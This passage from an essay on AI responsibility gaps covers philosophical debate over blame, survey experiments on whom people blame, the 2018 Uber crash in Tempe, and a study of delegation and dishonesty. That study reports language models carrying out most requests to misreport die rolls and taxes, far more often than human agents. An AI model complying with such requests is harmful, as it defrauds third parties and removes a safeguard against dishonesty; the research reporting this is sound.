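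The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget between treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegation puts some moral distance between the managers and the result, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He adds that people should not blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place.

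This last reply raises the question of why the hospital needs a machine. If the doctor does not deserve blame for choosing between her patients, her colleagues and the patients' families could stop blaming her. Danaher answers that people find this difficult and that she would feel guilty anyway, so a machine might help to break the habit. He does not test this psychological claim.

Others might abuse the argument. Facebook blamed its complex algorithms when it turned out that advertisers could target antisemites, although it controlled the algorithms and profited from the advertisements. Danaher wants institutions to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. But he also accepts that designers may sometimes have to make a system opaque. A programmer who has to specify exactly how much each patient's claim counts is making the tragic choice herself, so an opaque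 system may be the only kind that spares everyone. The older patient's family would then have neither an explanation nor anyone to blame, which seems a lot to ask of them for the sake of the doctor's peace of mind.

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof, who has called for closing such gaps, reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022. She liked that it made her question her assumptions, but she expected to keep arguing for closing gaps, with more nuance.

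### Doubts about the value of blame

Danaher questions blame only for tragic choices. Gogoshin questions it in general, and argues that the problem predates AI and that AI does not make it much worse. She asks what blame is supposed to achieve and whether people could achieve it in other ways. Her argument does not rely on the view, long held by some philosophers, that nobody deserves blame simply for having done wrong because nobody fully controls what kind of person they become.

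Philosophers have suggested many purposes for blame. It may deter people from doing wrong, or teach them to notice moral reasons they had overlooked. It can express a demand for respect and a hope that the wrongdoer will feel remorse. It can also be a protest, or a way of changing a relationship, as when someone stops trusting a partner who lied to her. When circumstances change, arguing about blame helps people work out what they now owe one another.

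Some of these purposes do not require anyone to be guilty. A company that must pay for every accident has a reason to prevent accidents, and engineers can learn from an accident that was nobody's fault. The insulin patient's family can protest against the way companies test pumps. But if nobody did wrong, nobody ought to feel remorse. An AI system could write a moving apology, but on the usual view the apology would not be sincere.

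The family's loss is therefore smaller than it first appears. They could reasonably want an admission from anyone who had wronged the woman, but if nobody did, there is nothing to admit. Gogoshin takes seriously the idea that people who do grave, malicious harm must not get away with it, though she thinks justice does not require retribution. She considers the people behind AI systems and their aims more important than how opaque or hard to control the systems are. A responsibility gap would do the most damage if it distracted attention from these people when they were to blame.

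### Whom people blame

Danaher's prediction depends partly on how people react when a machine does harm. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and analysed the answers of the 307 who were native speakers, passed an attention test and did not answer too quickly. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human in one version and an AI system that could make its own decisions in the other. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

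Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but still rated it above the middle of the scale on average. Sparrow had written that people typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants mostly did not. They also held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI pilot. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, the result was about the same in both versions, so blame that would have gone to the human pilot seems to have moved to the general.

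This supports Danaher's view that people will find someone to hold responsible, but Kneer and Christen did not ask whether anyone should be punished. Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked about punishment in surveys of more than 3,500 people, published in 2021. Participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots that had done harm, although they did not think the machines had minds and doubted that punishing them would achieve retribution or deterrence.

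In another experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, used punishment as a measure of blame. Kneer and Christen report that people who delegated a task to a machine could escape punishment more easily than those who delegated it to a human. They consider this consistent with their own results, because the general in their study received less blame for an AI pilot's bombing than a human pilot did for his own. But the general also received more blame for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human, which seems to conflict with the punishment finding. People's reactions probably depend on details such as how dangerous the task is, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting what a jury would do.

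These experiments can show how people assign blame, but not how they should. If every participant had blamed the general, Himmelreich could say that they were right because he took the risk, and Sparrow could say that they were being unfair to him. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl acknowledge that their findings alone may not be morally significant, since people can punish without ethical justification. The experiments are still useful to lawmakers who want to know whether the public will accept a rule, or whether companies could use a machine to deflect blame.

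### Cheating through a machine

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to have an excuse will take less care. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested a related idea, that people cheat more if they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. They asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned an extra four cents.

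One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave instructions to a simple program. The share of participants who were honest depended greatly on how they gave these instructions:

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data from which the program learned | about 50% |
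| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people never have to spell out a lie. But some of the difference may come from how they counted cheating. Only one of the dial's seven settings was honest, so someone who left it near the middle without much thought counted as a partial cheat.

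When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they were about as honest as those who had specified a rule for each roll. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment, participants earned money and reported it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than they wanted humans to, an average of 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

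Language models obeyed dishonest instructions much more often than people did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The four models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to reduce the models' compliance, but somebody has to write such a ban for each task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

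The experiments suggest that vague instructions let people feel less guilty than they are, and that an employee's refusal is a safeguard that a company may lose when it replaces her with an AI agent. They do not show that responsibility gaps cause dishonesty, because someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" knows roughly what will happen and is to blame for it.

Other experiments on delegation are more reassuring. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were about as generous to a partner's language model whether the partner had chosen to delegate or had been assigned the model at random. Another study, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, reports in its title that delegation can make people more cooperative. The effect on honesty in the die task may therefore not extend to other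 kinds of behaviour.

### The human nearest to the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Danaher explains that the blame falls unfairly on the system's user, who typically had no say in its design, instead of on those who own and control it. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's tests continue on 27 June could become a moral crumple zone if the company blamed them for the whole break-in.

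A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human.

Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking down. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that her phone had distracted her.

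The investigators also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the test drivers in each car from two to one.

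In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020 and was the only person convicted. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's term fits this outcome only partly. Vasquez could have looked up, and she knew that watching the road was her job, so she met the usual conditions for blame. But other people had decided to rely on one bored driver as the last safeguard, and none of them faced a criminal charge. If the outcome was unjust, it was because she took the blame for their mistakes as well as her own. Criminal courts are prone to this because prosecutors must prove each defendant's guilt separately, which is easier for one conspicuous mistake than for many small ones made in an office. The civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* could instead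 divide responsibility between the driver and the company.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, but the question of criminal blame took more than five years to resolve. Meanwhile, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to a different company, Waymo, and were a different model from the car that killed Herzberg. Kraaijeveld thinks the attacks look like scapegoating, though he admits nobody can be certain what the attackers wanted.
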